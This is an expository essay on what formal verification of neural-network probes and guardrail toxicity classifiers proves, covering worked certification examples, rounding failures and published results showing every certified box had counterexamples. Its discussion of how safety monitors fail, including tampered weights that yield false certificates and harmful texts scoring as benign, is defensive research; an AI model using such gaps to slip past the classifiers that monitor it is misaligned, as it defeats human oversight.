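# What formal verification of a probe's decision boundary does and does not establish

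## Probes, verifiers and the two claims that are easily confused

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the internal activity of a larger neural network. Researchers train probes to learn what a network represents, and engineers use them as monitors, for instance to flag harmful requests to a chatbot or people in view of a car's camera. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs someone thought to try. Since a probe is itself a small neural network, existing tools for verifying neural networks also work on probes. The proofs are about the probe's numerical inputs and outputs. People who want these proofs usually care about pedestrians or harmful requests, and drawing conclusions about those requires further premises that the tools do not supply.

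Suppose a network drives a car using a forward camera. Each frame enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The output of one chosen layer, perhaps a few hundred numbers, is the *activation* for that frame. It is a point in activation space (or latent space), which has one dimension for each number. The part of the network that computes the activation is the *encoder*. To build a probe for "pedestrian ahead", engineers collect frames, have people label which ones show a pedestrian in the car's path, run the frames through the encoder, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.

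The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation *a* by the matching weight in *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and outputs yes if the total, *w · a + b*, is above zero. The activations at which the total is exactly zero form the *decision boundary*. For a linear probe, this is a flat surface that divides the space in two, but it can bend if the probe has hidden layers.

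The probe is right about a frame when its answer matches the *oracle*, a standard of truth outside both the probe and the network. In the driving example, the oracle is whether a person is in the road ahead or, as a workable substitute, whether competent people looking at the frame would say so. Nobody has a formula for the oracle, so the engineers had to train a probe from examples.

### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

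A verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property of the output. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe verification as checking whether, for every input *x*, a precondition P(*x*) implies a postcondition Q(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the network. Both conditions are most often simple linear bounds. For the pedestrian probe, P might require every entry of the activation to lie within 0.1 of its value for one frame, and Q might require a score above zero.

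The field's standard query language, VNN-LIB, cannot refer to hidden neurons. To verify a probe over a region of activation space, an engineer therefore cuts the network at the chosen layer and submits the probe alone, with the activation as its input. The result then doesn't cover the camera or the encoder. Submitting the encoder and probe together, with a region of pixel values as input, covers the encoder too but usually takes much more computation, and the verified property is still about the probe's score.

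*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier for the common case, in which the property is that the network's answer stays constant across a region. The verifier returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample (a point in the region where the answer changes) and 0 for an inconclusive run, which leaves open whether the property holds. A "complete" verifier never returns 0 if it has unlimited time, but the problem is NP-hard and running times can grow exponentially, so in practice tools stop at a time limit. Solver output can be confusing because the user often has to submit the negated property. To prove that a probe answers yes throughout a region, for example, the user has the solver search for a point where it answers no. "UNSAT" then means that no such point exists, so the property holds, and "SAT" means that the solver found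 one.

The methods fall into a few families:

- Bound propagation pushes the whole region through the network layer by layer, over-estimating the range of each neuron, and succeeds if the lowest possible score is still above zero.
- Constraint solving, as in the tool Marabou, turns the network and the negated property into equations and inequalities and searches for a solution.
- Branch-and-bound runs a bounding method and, wherever the bounds are too loose to decide, splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again.
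- Lipschitz methods start from a limit on how fast the score can change as the activation moves, and work out how far the activation can go before the answer could flip.

### The formal claim and the semantic claim

If the verifier succeeds, the engineer has a certificate for the *formal claim* that the probe answers yes everywhere in region R. The car's passengers and the people on the crossing need the *semantic claim* that there is a pedestrian when the probe answers yes, and that the probe answers yes when there is a pedestrian. The second part is more urgent for the people on the crossing. For both parts to hold, the probe must agree with the oracle on the inputs that matter.

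The formal claim quantifies over vectors, while the semantic claim quantifies over road scenes and uses the word "pedestrian", which appears nowhere in the query. Relabelling the same weights as a "letterbox ahead" probe would leave the proof unchanged. A probe that outputs yes for every input would also pass verification, for any region. Conversely, a probe could agree with the oracle on every frame a camera will ever record and still fail verification, if the counterexample is a vector that no frame produces.

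That last possibility is common in practice. Ideally, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, a specification would cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. Even with a trivial encoding, where 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", a verifier that works over the whole interval between them will also include 0.97, which has no meaning in the application.

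Some verification queries seem to be about the world. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, concerns a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft from five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding plane and its relative speed. One property its engineers specified is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. A person can understand this property from the query because each input has an assigned physical meaning, and "directly ahead and closing" is a set of intervals on those inputs. The entries of an activation have no assigned meanings because their values come from training, and no engineer can write down the intervals that amount to "pedestrian". Connecting the vectors to the world therefore depends on sensor calibration in ACAS Xu, but on a learned encoder in the case of a probe.

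### Smith's argument about models and the Moon

Computer scientists were arguing about this gap well before anyone applied verification to neural networks. The clearest early statement is *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk that the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith prepared for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Smith (1985) opens with the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, which indicated a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960. The radar's signals were reflecting off the rising Moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Yet the radars had worked up to every specification, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*.

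Smith's explanation starts from how people build software. A designer forms a model of the problem, which keeps some features of the world and leaves out the rest, and then writes the program in the model's terms. For example, a traffic light controller models a waiting vehicle as a quantity of metal over a detector buried in the road, so it can miss a bicycle and leave the cyclist waiting at a red light for a long time. That detector is close to being a probe for "vehicle waiting", and the cyclist is a case where its reading doesn't match the concept.

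Smith argued that a proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. But the program and specification are both formal descriptions written in terms of the same model, so Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Such a proof doesn't address the relation between the model and the world, for which Smith thought there was no theory at all. There is no reason to think that a proof of the 1960 system's correctness would have revealed the problem with the Moon. Simulation has the same limit, since a simulator is also built from a model. In the driving example, a probe's good performance on simulated streets shows only that its output matches the simulator's representation of pedestrians.

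Even a purely arithmetic specification can miss what its writer wanted. Smith imagines a program that must take a number C and return A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves it correct, runs it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. Ruling out 1 as an answer still permits −1 and −14. Smith still thought proofs were useful, largely because attempting one forces people to spell out their model, which tends to expose mistakes.

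The best direct reply is from Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) objects that Smith's conclusion is too general. A scale model of an aircraft is separate from the aircraft, so one can reasonably ask how well it matches. But some requirements involve no such model. If a program has to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the requirement is itself mathematical, and a proof can establish (hardware faults aside) that the program does what its users want. Ladkin also argues that judging whether a model fits the world requires some access to the world apart from the model, and that it should then sometimes be possible to put the relevant feature of the world directly into the specification.

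This seems right to me as far as arithmetic goes, but it gives little help with pedestrians.

Engineers can consult the oracle by looking at the street, but nobody knows how to write what they see as a condition on pixels or activations. Ladkin concedes this difficulty in Smith's own cases, the missile-warning system and a machine that doses drugs, where it may not be possible to prove exactly that the system does what users intend.

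### Fetzer's attack and the replies

Three years after Smith's talk, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that the notion of verification rests on an equivocation. Deduction can settle the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program on a real computer is a physical cause of events, and we know about physical causes from experience, which leaves room for uncertainty. Fetzer concluded that a complete guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

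Fetzer's gap is between the abstract program and the machine that runs it, while Smith's is between the designer's model and the world in which the machine acts. A probe has both. One example of Fetzer's gap is that most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard that found floating-point counterexamples to properties verifiers had proved. The missing pedestrian is an example of Smith's gap.

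Fetzer received angry replies, some of them good. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) argued that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since researchers in the field did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware. They also warned that the same reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that he was targeting the position of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

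The logician Jon Barwise gave the most careful defence of program verification in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treats it as applied mathematics, like the calculation of an orbit. The theorems are about a model, and they apply to the physical thing to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise thought both sides of the debate were prone to a "Fallacy of Identification", the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Every application of mathematics has a gap between the two, so the gap is not a special problem for verification. The evidence that the model fits is what matters, and it is unusually strong for computers because people designed the circuits to behave like the logic. Barwise also reports a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith), who argued that denying any relation between a physical logic gate and its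 Boolean function would make physical science impossible.

I find this convincing against Fetzer's pessimism.

The defence covers only program correctness, which Barwise separates from the correctness of a whole computer system. The latter also needs a reliable model of the system's surroundings and users, and there, Barwise writes, "things are not so rosy", because many bugs in working software come from situations that nobody anticipated.

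In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, John McCarthy (1989) draws nearly the same distinction using two terms from the philosophy of language. His example is a program that directs aircraft to land. Its "illocutionary" specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has reported off the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Its "perlocutionary" specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios and obedient pilots. Proving that meeting the first specification ensures the second would require a mathematical theory of those as well.

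A certificate for a probe meets an illocutionary specification. To meet the perlocutionary one, an engineer would need a theory connecting people in the road to the region R through the light, the lens and the encoder. No such theory exists for a learned encoder and an open street, so the argument has to rely on a sample of labelled frames.

By 1990 the dispute had cooled. Fetzer (1990), in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, held that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, an opponent in the exchange, could disagree with "effectively none of it". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's case works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof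 of its functions, still test it, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

### Probe outputs in a safety argument

The two claims are easy to confuse in a long safety argument. Suppose a team proves that the car's controller brakes whenever the pedestrian flag is on, and a verifier proves that the probe turns the flag on everywhere in R. Together, these proofs establish that the car brakes for every activation in R. The team will probably summarize this as "the car brakes for pedestrians", but that also requires pedestrians to produce activations in R (the coverage premise). If needless braking is also a hazard, the team needs the purity premise too, that frames without pedestrians produce activations outside R.

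Suppose a man carrying a large sheet of plywood across the road produces an activation outside R, the probe outputs "no", and the car does not brake. Both theorems are still true, and rechecking the proofs would reveal no error, just as checking the Thule radar against its specification would have revealed no fault. If the probe's miss rate in labelled tests were one pedestrian in a hundred, the proofs about the controller would not change it.

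The certificate rules out one kind of failure, in which a shift of the activation within R flips the probe's answer, and no amount of sampling could rule that out completely. The team makes a mistake if it applies the word "verified" to the presence of a person rather than to the probe's behaviour in R, and cuts back on road tests as a result. The mistake often comes from the notation. Once an engineer has named the probe's output `pedestrian_ahead`, the rest of the argument can use the variable as though it recorded whether a person is there.

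## A small probe worked by hand

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a trained linear probe computes the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5. The probe reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero, so its decision boundary is the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 5. A camera frame with the activation (3, 2) scores 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the probe reports a pedestrian. Real probes read hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

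### The certified radius and the box

The score falls fastest when the activation moves directly against the weights (3, 4), a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. A move of length *r* in any direction therefore lowers the score by at most 5*r*, so losing all 12 points takes a move of at least 12/5 = 2.4. Every activation closer than 2.4 to (3, 2) gets a yes. This certified radius is exact, because a move of 2.4 straight towards the boundary ends at (1.56, 0.08), where the score is zero. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying a linear classifier is trivial because the distance to its boundary has a formula.

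The radius depends on how the engineer measures distance. If each entry may move separately by up to *r*, the worst case is lowering both entries by *r*, which reduces the score by 3*r* + 4*r* = 7*r*, so the radius is 12/7, or about 1.71. The gap between this radius and the Euclidean one widens as the number of entries grows. For a probe with 400 equal weights, the per-entry radius is a twentieth of the Euclidean one.

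An engineer can also pick the region first, such as the box with *a* between 2 and 4 and *b* between 1 and 3. Both weights are positive, so the score is lowest where both entries are smallest, at the corner (2, 1), where it is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. Because 5 is above zero, this one calculation proves that the probe answers yes throughout the box. (For a negative weight, the worst case is the upper end of the entry's range.) A leading verifier's method uses the same worst-corner rule as its last step, as described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

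If we enlarge the box so that *a* runs from 0 to 4 and *b* from 0 to 3, the corner (0, 0) scores −5. A verifier therefore returns that corner as a counterexample, and the certificate fails for the whole box, even though the probe classifies only about 9% of the box's area as no.

Whether (0, 0) matters depends on the encoder. Suppose that *a* + *b* is at least 2 for every frame the camera can record. Within the box, the probe outputs no only at points where *a* + *b* is at most 5/3, so no frame can produce any of those points, including (0, 0). The verifier's result is correct for the box, but the failure it found cannot happen. If the engineer adds the condition *a* + *b* ≥ 2 to the query, the lowest score becomes 1, at (2, 0), and the proof succeeds.

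It is hard to know whether the condition holds. A sample of frames can't establish it, because the next frame might break it, and a proof would have to cover the encoder on every frame the camera could record, a set nobody has defined. Much of the vector space corresponds to no meaningful input, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the "embedding gap". Even when a proof succeeds, the size of the certified region is therefore a poor guide to how many real situations it contains. For example, the disc of radius 2.4 around (3, 2) has an area of about 18, but the activations of real frames might lie along a thin curve inside it.

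### Probes with hidden layers

With a hidden layer, the boundary can bend, so checking one corner is no longer enough. Consider a second probe with two hidden neurons. The first computes *a* − *b* and the second *b* − *a*, and each replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). The score is 3.5 minus both neurons' outputs. Over the smaller box, *a* − *b* runs from −1 to 3, so the first neuron's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 1. The crudest form of bound propagation assumes both outputs can reach their maximum together, which gives a lower bound of 3.5 − 3 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the score stays positive over the box. The bound is too loose because whenever one neuron's output is positive, the other's is zero.

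Branch-and-bound recovers the proof by splitting the box along the line *a* = *b*. Where *a* is larger, the second neuron is zero and the score is at least 0.5. Where *b* is larger, the first neuron is zero and the score is at least 2.5. Both parts pass, so the probe outputs yes throughout the box.

In the first step, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range. This preserves some information about how the neurons depend on the same inputs, so the bounds are tighter. For this probe, the lines give the bound of 0.5 without any split. When a split is needed, the verifier continues until it has proved every piece or, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, found a counterexample in one. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, since a network with *N* ReLUs has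 up to 2^*N* on-off patterns, according to *Learning to Split* (2025).

Such tools can easily handle a probe with one or two hidden layers, but the encoder is much harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN placed first. The competition included a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the queries about it let only a single pixel change. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the benchmark's designers had to cut the networks down to two or three layers, and the resulting image classifiers were right only about 60% of the time. An engineer whose encoder is a large transformer will in most cases have to verify the probe without the encoder.

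### Lipschitz bounds

The 5 in 12/5 is the probe's Lipschitz constant. If a probe's score changes by at most *L* per unit of movement, its answer cannot change within a distance of score/*L*. Once a valid *L* is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the probe. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that finding the smallest valid *L* for a network is NP-hard. A faster alternative is to multiply the constants of the layers, but Brau and colleagues warn that this product is typically far too pessimistic. In the probe with two hidden neurons, the layers have constants 2 and √2, so the product is about 2.83, while the true constant is √2, or about 1.41. At (3, 2) the score is 2.5, so the product certifies a radius of 0.88, half the actual distance of 1.77 to the boundary.

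A small Lipschitz constant is not a merit in itself, though it is sometimes presented as one. Dividing every number in the first probe by ten gives 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* − 0.5. The constant drops from 5 to 0.5, but the score at (3, 2) also drops from 12 to 1.2, so the radius is still 2.4 and the boundary hasn't moved. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) repeats the general point that dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant *L* always makes its constant 1. A probe that gives every activation a score of 1 has a constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius, but it detects nothing.

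The ratio of score to constant is a distance in activation space. Some designers of robot failure detectors compare such a distance with the error of the robot's own predictions. But rain on the lens changes the camera frame, so somebody worried about rain has to convert the distance to one between frames. If the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 100, a change of size *d* in the frame moves the activation by at most 100*d*, and the certified radius for frames is 2.4/100 = 0.024. If a frame has 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, an even change within that radius can alter each value by at most 0.00024, about a sixteenth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

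### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

A constant of 100 is optimistic for a transformer. Its attention layers multiply the input by itself, and a product becomes more sensitive as its factors grow, so no single constant covers all inputs. Bounds exist for inputs of limited size, but they grow with the length of the sequence and the magnitude of the input, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, is a much smaller concern. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives 1/2 as its tight constant.

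Newhouse and colleagues trained modified transformers with a Lipschitz bound enforced throughout. Their model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. When they relaxed the constraint enough to match the baseline, the bound rose to 10^264. Dividing by a number that large leaves a certified radius too small to be useful. The bound may be very loose, though. On one large batch of text, the largest activation entry in the relaxed model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The model's real sensitivity could therefore be modest, but a certificate can rely only on a proven bound.

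Work from 2026 mostly changes the architecture. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes certified image classifiers that have over a billion parameters and replace attention with simple shifts of the data. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* introduces a transformer whose Lipschitz constant with respect to its query is 1 for any fixed context. Neither result gives a bound for a standard transformer that is already trained. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

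The published work closest to the probe setting is *WARP* (2026), a method that repairs language transformers and certifies a radius around their hidden representations. It calculates the radius by dividing a guaranteed margin by a Lipschitz bound, as in the 12/5 example. The radius is a distance between representations, so it does not establish how much a sentence could change before its representation moved that far.

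### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

These calculations all use exact numbers, but computers round. Rounding doesn't matter for a frame with a score of 12, but it can flip the answer for an activation very close to the boundary. Rounding caused enough trouble in the verification competition that the organisers changed the rules for 2026. Ladner and colleagues now put a counterexample in a separate category if it violates the property only up to a tolerance of 0.0001, since the same point may be a violation in one implementation and not in another. Cordeiro and colleagues also mention that counterexamples on some competition benchmarks may not exist in the floating-point network.

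The most informative measurements are in Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. On three normally trained image classifiers, the deployed networks violated some certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, Murray's search found no certified test image that failed. Murray then altered the networks' weights. This barely changed their behaviour in exact arithmetic but made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

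This suggests that rounding is a minor worry at ordinary margins for a probe that a team has trained itself. Rounding is a serious worry if the encoder or probe comes from a source the team doesn't trust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of verifier in *No Soundness in the Real World*. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks, whose results can depend on numerical precision and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

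Murray built a certifier whose proof also bounds the rounding error at every point within the radius. In 32-bit arithmetic, including this bound reduced the share of certified test cases by about six percentage points or less on five of six models, but on the photograph classifier the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier certified nothing. It also rejects any 16-bit layer with 2,048 or more inputs, because its error bounds become useless at that size, and many language models have activations longer than that.

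The alternative is to verify the program code itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose tools on 912 neural network programs and found them far from ready. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% of the programs and incorrect verdicts for 3%.

### One certificate and two oracles

Even if the arithmetic is correct, the certificate for the smaller box doesn't establish whether the probe is right about pedestrians. Suppose one oracle counts every activation in the box as a pedestrian and another counts none. The certificate is true under both, but the probe is right everywhere in the box under the first and wrong everywhere under the second. The same construction works for any probe and any non-empty region, so a certificate of this form can't imply that even one of the probe's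 answers is correct, however large the region.

The probe was trained on frames that people had labelled, and those labels are good evidence against the second oracle. An engineer might fairly object that the oracle is absurd for that reason, but the labels would be equally good evidence if nobody had run a verifier.

Certified wrong answers are easy to find in published results. One of Murray's models sorts particle-physics events into two classes. In exact arithmetic, 82.9% of its 500,000 test cases had a certificate, but only 62.7% had both a certificate and the correct class. The remaining 20.2%, roughly 100,000 cases, had certificates for wrong answers. The same gap is 0.3% for the digit classifier. Both models underwent the same kind of check, and the difference comes from how well each network had learned its task. Brau and colleagues also note that when a model is confidently wrong,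 a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. They write that certifying correctness would require access to the ground truth when the model runs, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

### Purity and coverage

Two premises connect a certified region *R* to the oracle. The purity premise is that every frame with an activation in *R* shows a pedestrian, and the coverage premise is that every frame that shows a pedestrian has an activation in *R*. Both apply only to frames that the car could encounter in use.

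If a frame's activation is in *R*, the certificate guarantees that the probe outputs yes, and purity guarantees that the frame shows a pedestrian, so the output is correct. Together they establish nothing about frames outside *R*. The frame with the man carrying plywood might have the activation (0.5, 0.5), which scores −1.5, and the probe would fail to detect him without contradicting either the certificate or purity.

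Coverage rules that case out. If a frame shows a pedestrian, its activation is in *R* by coverage, and the probe outputs yes by the certificate, so the probe misses no pedestrians. It may still raise false alarms, because coverage alone does not keep the activations of other frames out of *R*. For example, a frame showing only a lamp post could have its activation at (3, 1.5), where the probe's score is 10.

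Even with all three, the probe can still be wrong. An activation of (5, 5) is outside the box and scores 30, so the probe answers yes, but by coverage no frame with that activation shows a pedestrian. To prove that the probe always agrees with the oracle, we would also have to prove that it answers no for every frame outside *R*. And if purity and coverage both hold exactly, an engineer does not need the probe, because checking whether a frame's activation is in the box is enough to tell whether the frame shows a pedestrian.

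A larger region makes coverage more plausible, but it makes purity less plausible and the certificate harder to get. Suppose the engineer takes *R* to be every activation with a score above zero. The certificate is then true by definition. Purity means that the probe has no false alarms, and coverage means that it has no misses, so together the two premises restate the semantic claim. A region containing only (3, 2) might well be pure, but it would cover almost nothing. In practice people use regions between these extremes, such as boxes around the activations of texts that labellers have called toxic.

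For some encoders, no choice of region works. If a pedestrian and a life-size poster of one produce the same activation, any region containing that activation is impure, and any probe on that layer will misclassify one of the two.

"Pure" and "coverage" have another meaning in the verification literature. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) calls a box pure if the network gives the desired output throughout it, and defines coverage as the share of all inputs producing that output that the boxes contain. A certified box is perfectly pure in this sense, but it might contain no pedestrians.

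### What the proof adds to a labelled test

Exact coverage is unrealistic on an open road, but a team can estimate how often coverage fails. Given a certificate, the probe can miss a pedestrian only if the activation is outside *R*. The miss rate is therefore at most the share of pedestrian frames whose activations fall outside *R*, which seems to turn the proof into a safety figure.

Suppose the team collects 1,000 new frames with pedestrians and finds 50 outside the box. With the certificate, its best estimate is that the probe misses at most 5% of pedestrians, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 6.3%. But the team could also run the probe on the same frames and count the misses. If the probe misses 10 of the 50, the estimate is 1% and the upper limit is about 1.7%. The direct count can never give a higher figure than the certificate, because every miss is a frame outside the box.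 If all 1,000 frames fall in the box, the two methods tie, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Both methods take the same labelling effort, and the direct count needs no verifier.

This comparison assumes that the team fixed both the box and the probe before collecting the frames. If engineers keep adjusting the probe and testing it on the same 1,000 frames, the direct count becomes too optimistic. The coverage estimate for a fixed box is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the probe, so it applies to every probe they certify over that box. This is an advantage of the certificate, although a fresh set of labelled frames would also solve the problem.

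The larger gain is that the proof holds for every point in the region, whatever the distribution of frames. Marzari and colleagues use a classical formula to decide how many random points to sample. If ln δ / ln *s* points all have the desired answer, we can have confidence 1 − δ that at least a share *s* of the region's volume has it. For 99% confidence in 99% of the volume, the formula requires 459 points. The remaining 1% could still contain an activation with the wrong answer that random frames almost never produce but an attacker could find by searching, and a proof rules this out.

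To use this, the team needs a reason, independent of the test frames, to expect the activation to stay in the region. For instance, an analysis of the sensor might show that electrical noise moves the activation of the frame at (3, 2) by no more than 1.5. The certified radius is 2.4, so the probe will output yes under all such noise, including patterns nobody has tested. If the original frame showed a pedestrian, the noise cannot cause a miss.

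A change of season is harder to handle. The certificate still holds in winter, but people in winter coats may produce activations outside the box, and the summer coverage estimate doesn't rule this out. The team would have to label winter frames to measure coverage again, and it could use those same frames to count the probe's misses directly.

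## Toxicity classifiers certified over regions of known toxic text

Companies that run chatbots often screen messages with a guardrail classifier, a model that flags harmful text. They usually test these classifiers by red-teaming, or attacking them and counting the attacks that get through. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove how such classifiers behave. They trained toxicity classifiers on top of three language models (BERT, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B) and tried to certify each one over regions of activation space fitted to 10,000 toxic texts.

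Each classifier ends with the same calculation as a linear probe, *w · a + b*, applied to the encoder's last activation. A sigmoid converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags text that scores above a threshold. Training these classifiers also adjusted the encoder, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves it unchanged. Kezins and colleagues verified only the last step. The sigmoid rises whenever the total rises, so the worst-corner calculation still works for a box.

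### Regions built from sentences

Engineers often verify image networks over small changes to the input, such as a slight increase in brightness. This makes little sense for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, therefore worked with the activations of whole sentences. They studied small classifiers that screen questions to a chatbot. One had to recognise people asking whether they were talking to a machine, and another had to recognise medical queries.

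The tightest convex region around a set of activations is their convex hull, but computing it takes far too long in many dimensions. A box needs only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. But if the activations form a long diagonal cloud, an upright box around them is mostly empty. Casadio and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the cloud is most spread out, and aligned the box with them. Rotating the weights to match leaves every score unchanged, so the tighter box adds no error to the proof. They also trimmed boxes to exclude sentences of the wrong class, or split the data into clusters and drew a box around each.

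The verifier could not certify a large trimmed box around all the sentences of one class, and it certified almost none of the large boxes drawn when the team grouped sentences into 50 to 250 clusters. It certified up to 99.6% of tiny cubes drawn around individual sentences, but such a cube may contain no sentence except the one at its centre. A better compromise was to draw a box around each sentence and automatic rewrites of it, such as misspellings and paraphrases. After the team trained a network to resist changes within these boxes, the verifier could certify up to 83.5% of them for the medical data.

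Casadio and colleagues also tested purity by looking for sentences of the wrong class inside verified boxes, and found them in at most 0.09% of the boxes. For instance, "You a chump" fell inside a box for questions about whether the chatbot is a machine. The proof over that box is valid, so it guarantees that the classifier gets this sentence wrong. The true share of such boxes could be higher, because the search covered only the sentences in the datasets and rewrites of them. The measured share also depends on labels that people do not always agree about. When two annotators judged whether rewrites still belonged to the original class, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

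Kezins and colleagues adopted the rotated boxes but went back to large regions. Their first type of region is one box around the activations of all 10,000 toxic texts. For the second, they used the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense clusters of activations and put a separate box around each cluster.

The third type of region is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the toxic activations as one or more bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a centre *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how far it spreads in each direction. Since the final layer is linear, the totals for each cloud follow an ordinary bell curve with mean *w · μ + b* and variance *wᵀΣw*. The share of this curve above the threshold is the "probabilistic certificate". With several clouds, the certificate is the weighted average of their shares.

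### Results for the three classifiers

Every box configuration had a counterexample for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues tried two thresholds, both chosen using 100 toxic and 100 benign texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech and harmless text. The "optimal" threshold balances misses against false alarms. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 toxic texts, so the classifier catches all of them. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. The counts of flagged texts in the table below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

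| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic texts flagged, of 100 | Benign texts flagged, of 100 | Mixture certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (optimal) | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 (optimal) | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100 | 59 | 100% |

The team also checked how well its regions matched toxicity by building them from 9,900 of the toxic texts and testing them on the other 100 and on the 100 benign texts. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts. Clustering raised this to 28% at best, while the toxic share of the test texts inside the regions fell from 89% to about 64%.

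The number of dimensions could explain much of the result from which Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a wide, scattered region. If the held-out texts resemble the others, each has a 1 in 9,901 chance of exceeding the highest of 9,900 earlier values on a given coordinate, and the same chance of falling below the lowest. Llama's activation has 4,096 coordinates, so a new text falls outside the box on an average of 0.83 of them. If the coordinates were independent, about 44% of new texts would fall inside the box. Fitting the box's axes to the same 9,900 texts would lower that share further. For 768 coordinates, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the same estimate is 86%, and the measured figure for GPT-2 was 83%.

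GPT-2's box has the opposite weakness, because it also includes many benign texts. Only 56% of the held-out texts inside it were toxic, so along with 83 toxic texts it must have contained about 65 of the 100 benign ones. Certifying this box would have proved that the classifier flags most of the benign texts in the sample.

### Why every box had a counterexample

Kezins and colleagues call their counterexamples "safety holes". Because these holes might lie in parts of the box that contain no real text, they also ran the classifiers on the 10,000 texts used to build the regions. Some of these texts scored far below both thresholds, with lows of 0.070 for BERT, 0.003 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-2. One of the exchanges that passed as non-toxic began with a list of sexist remarks.

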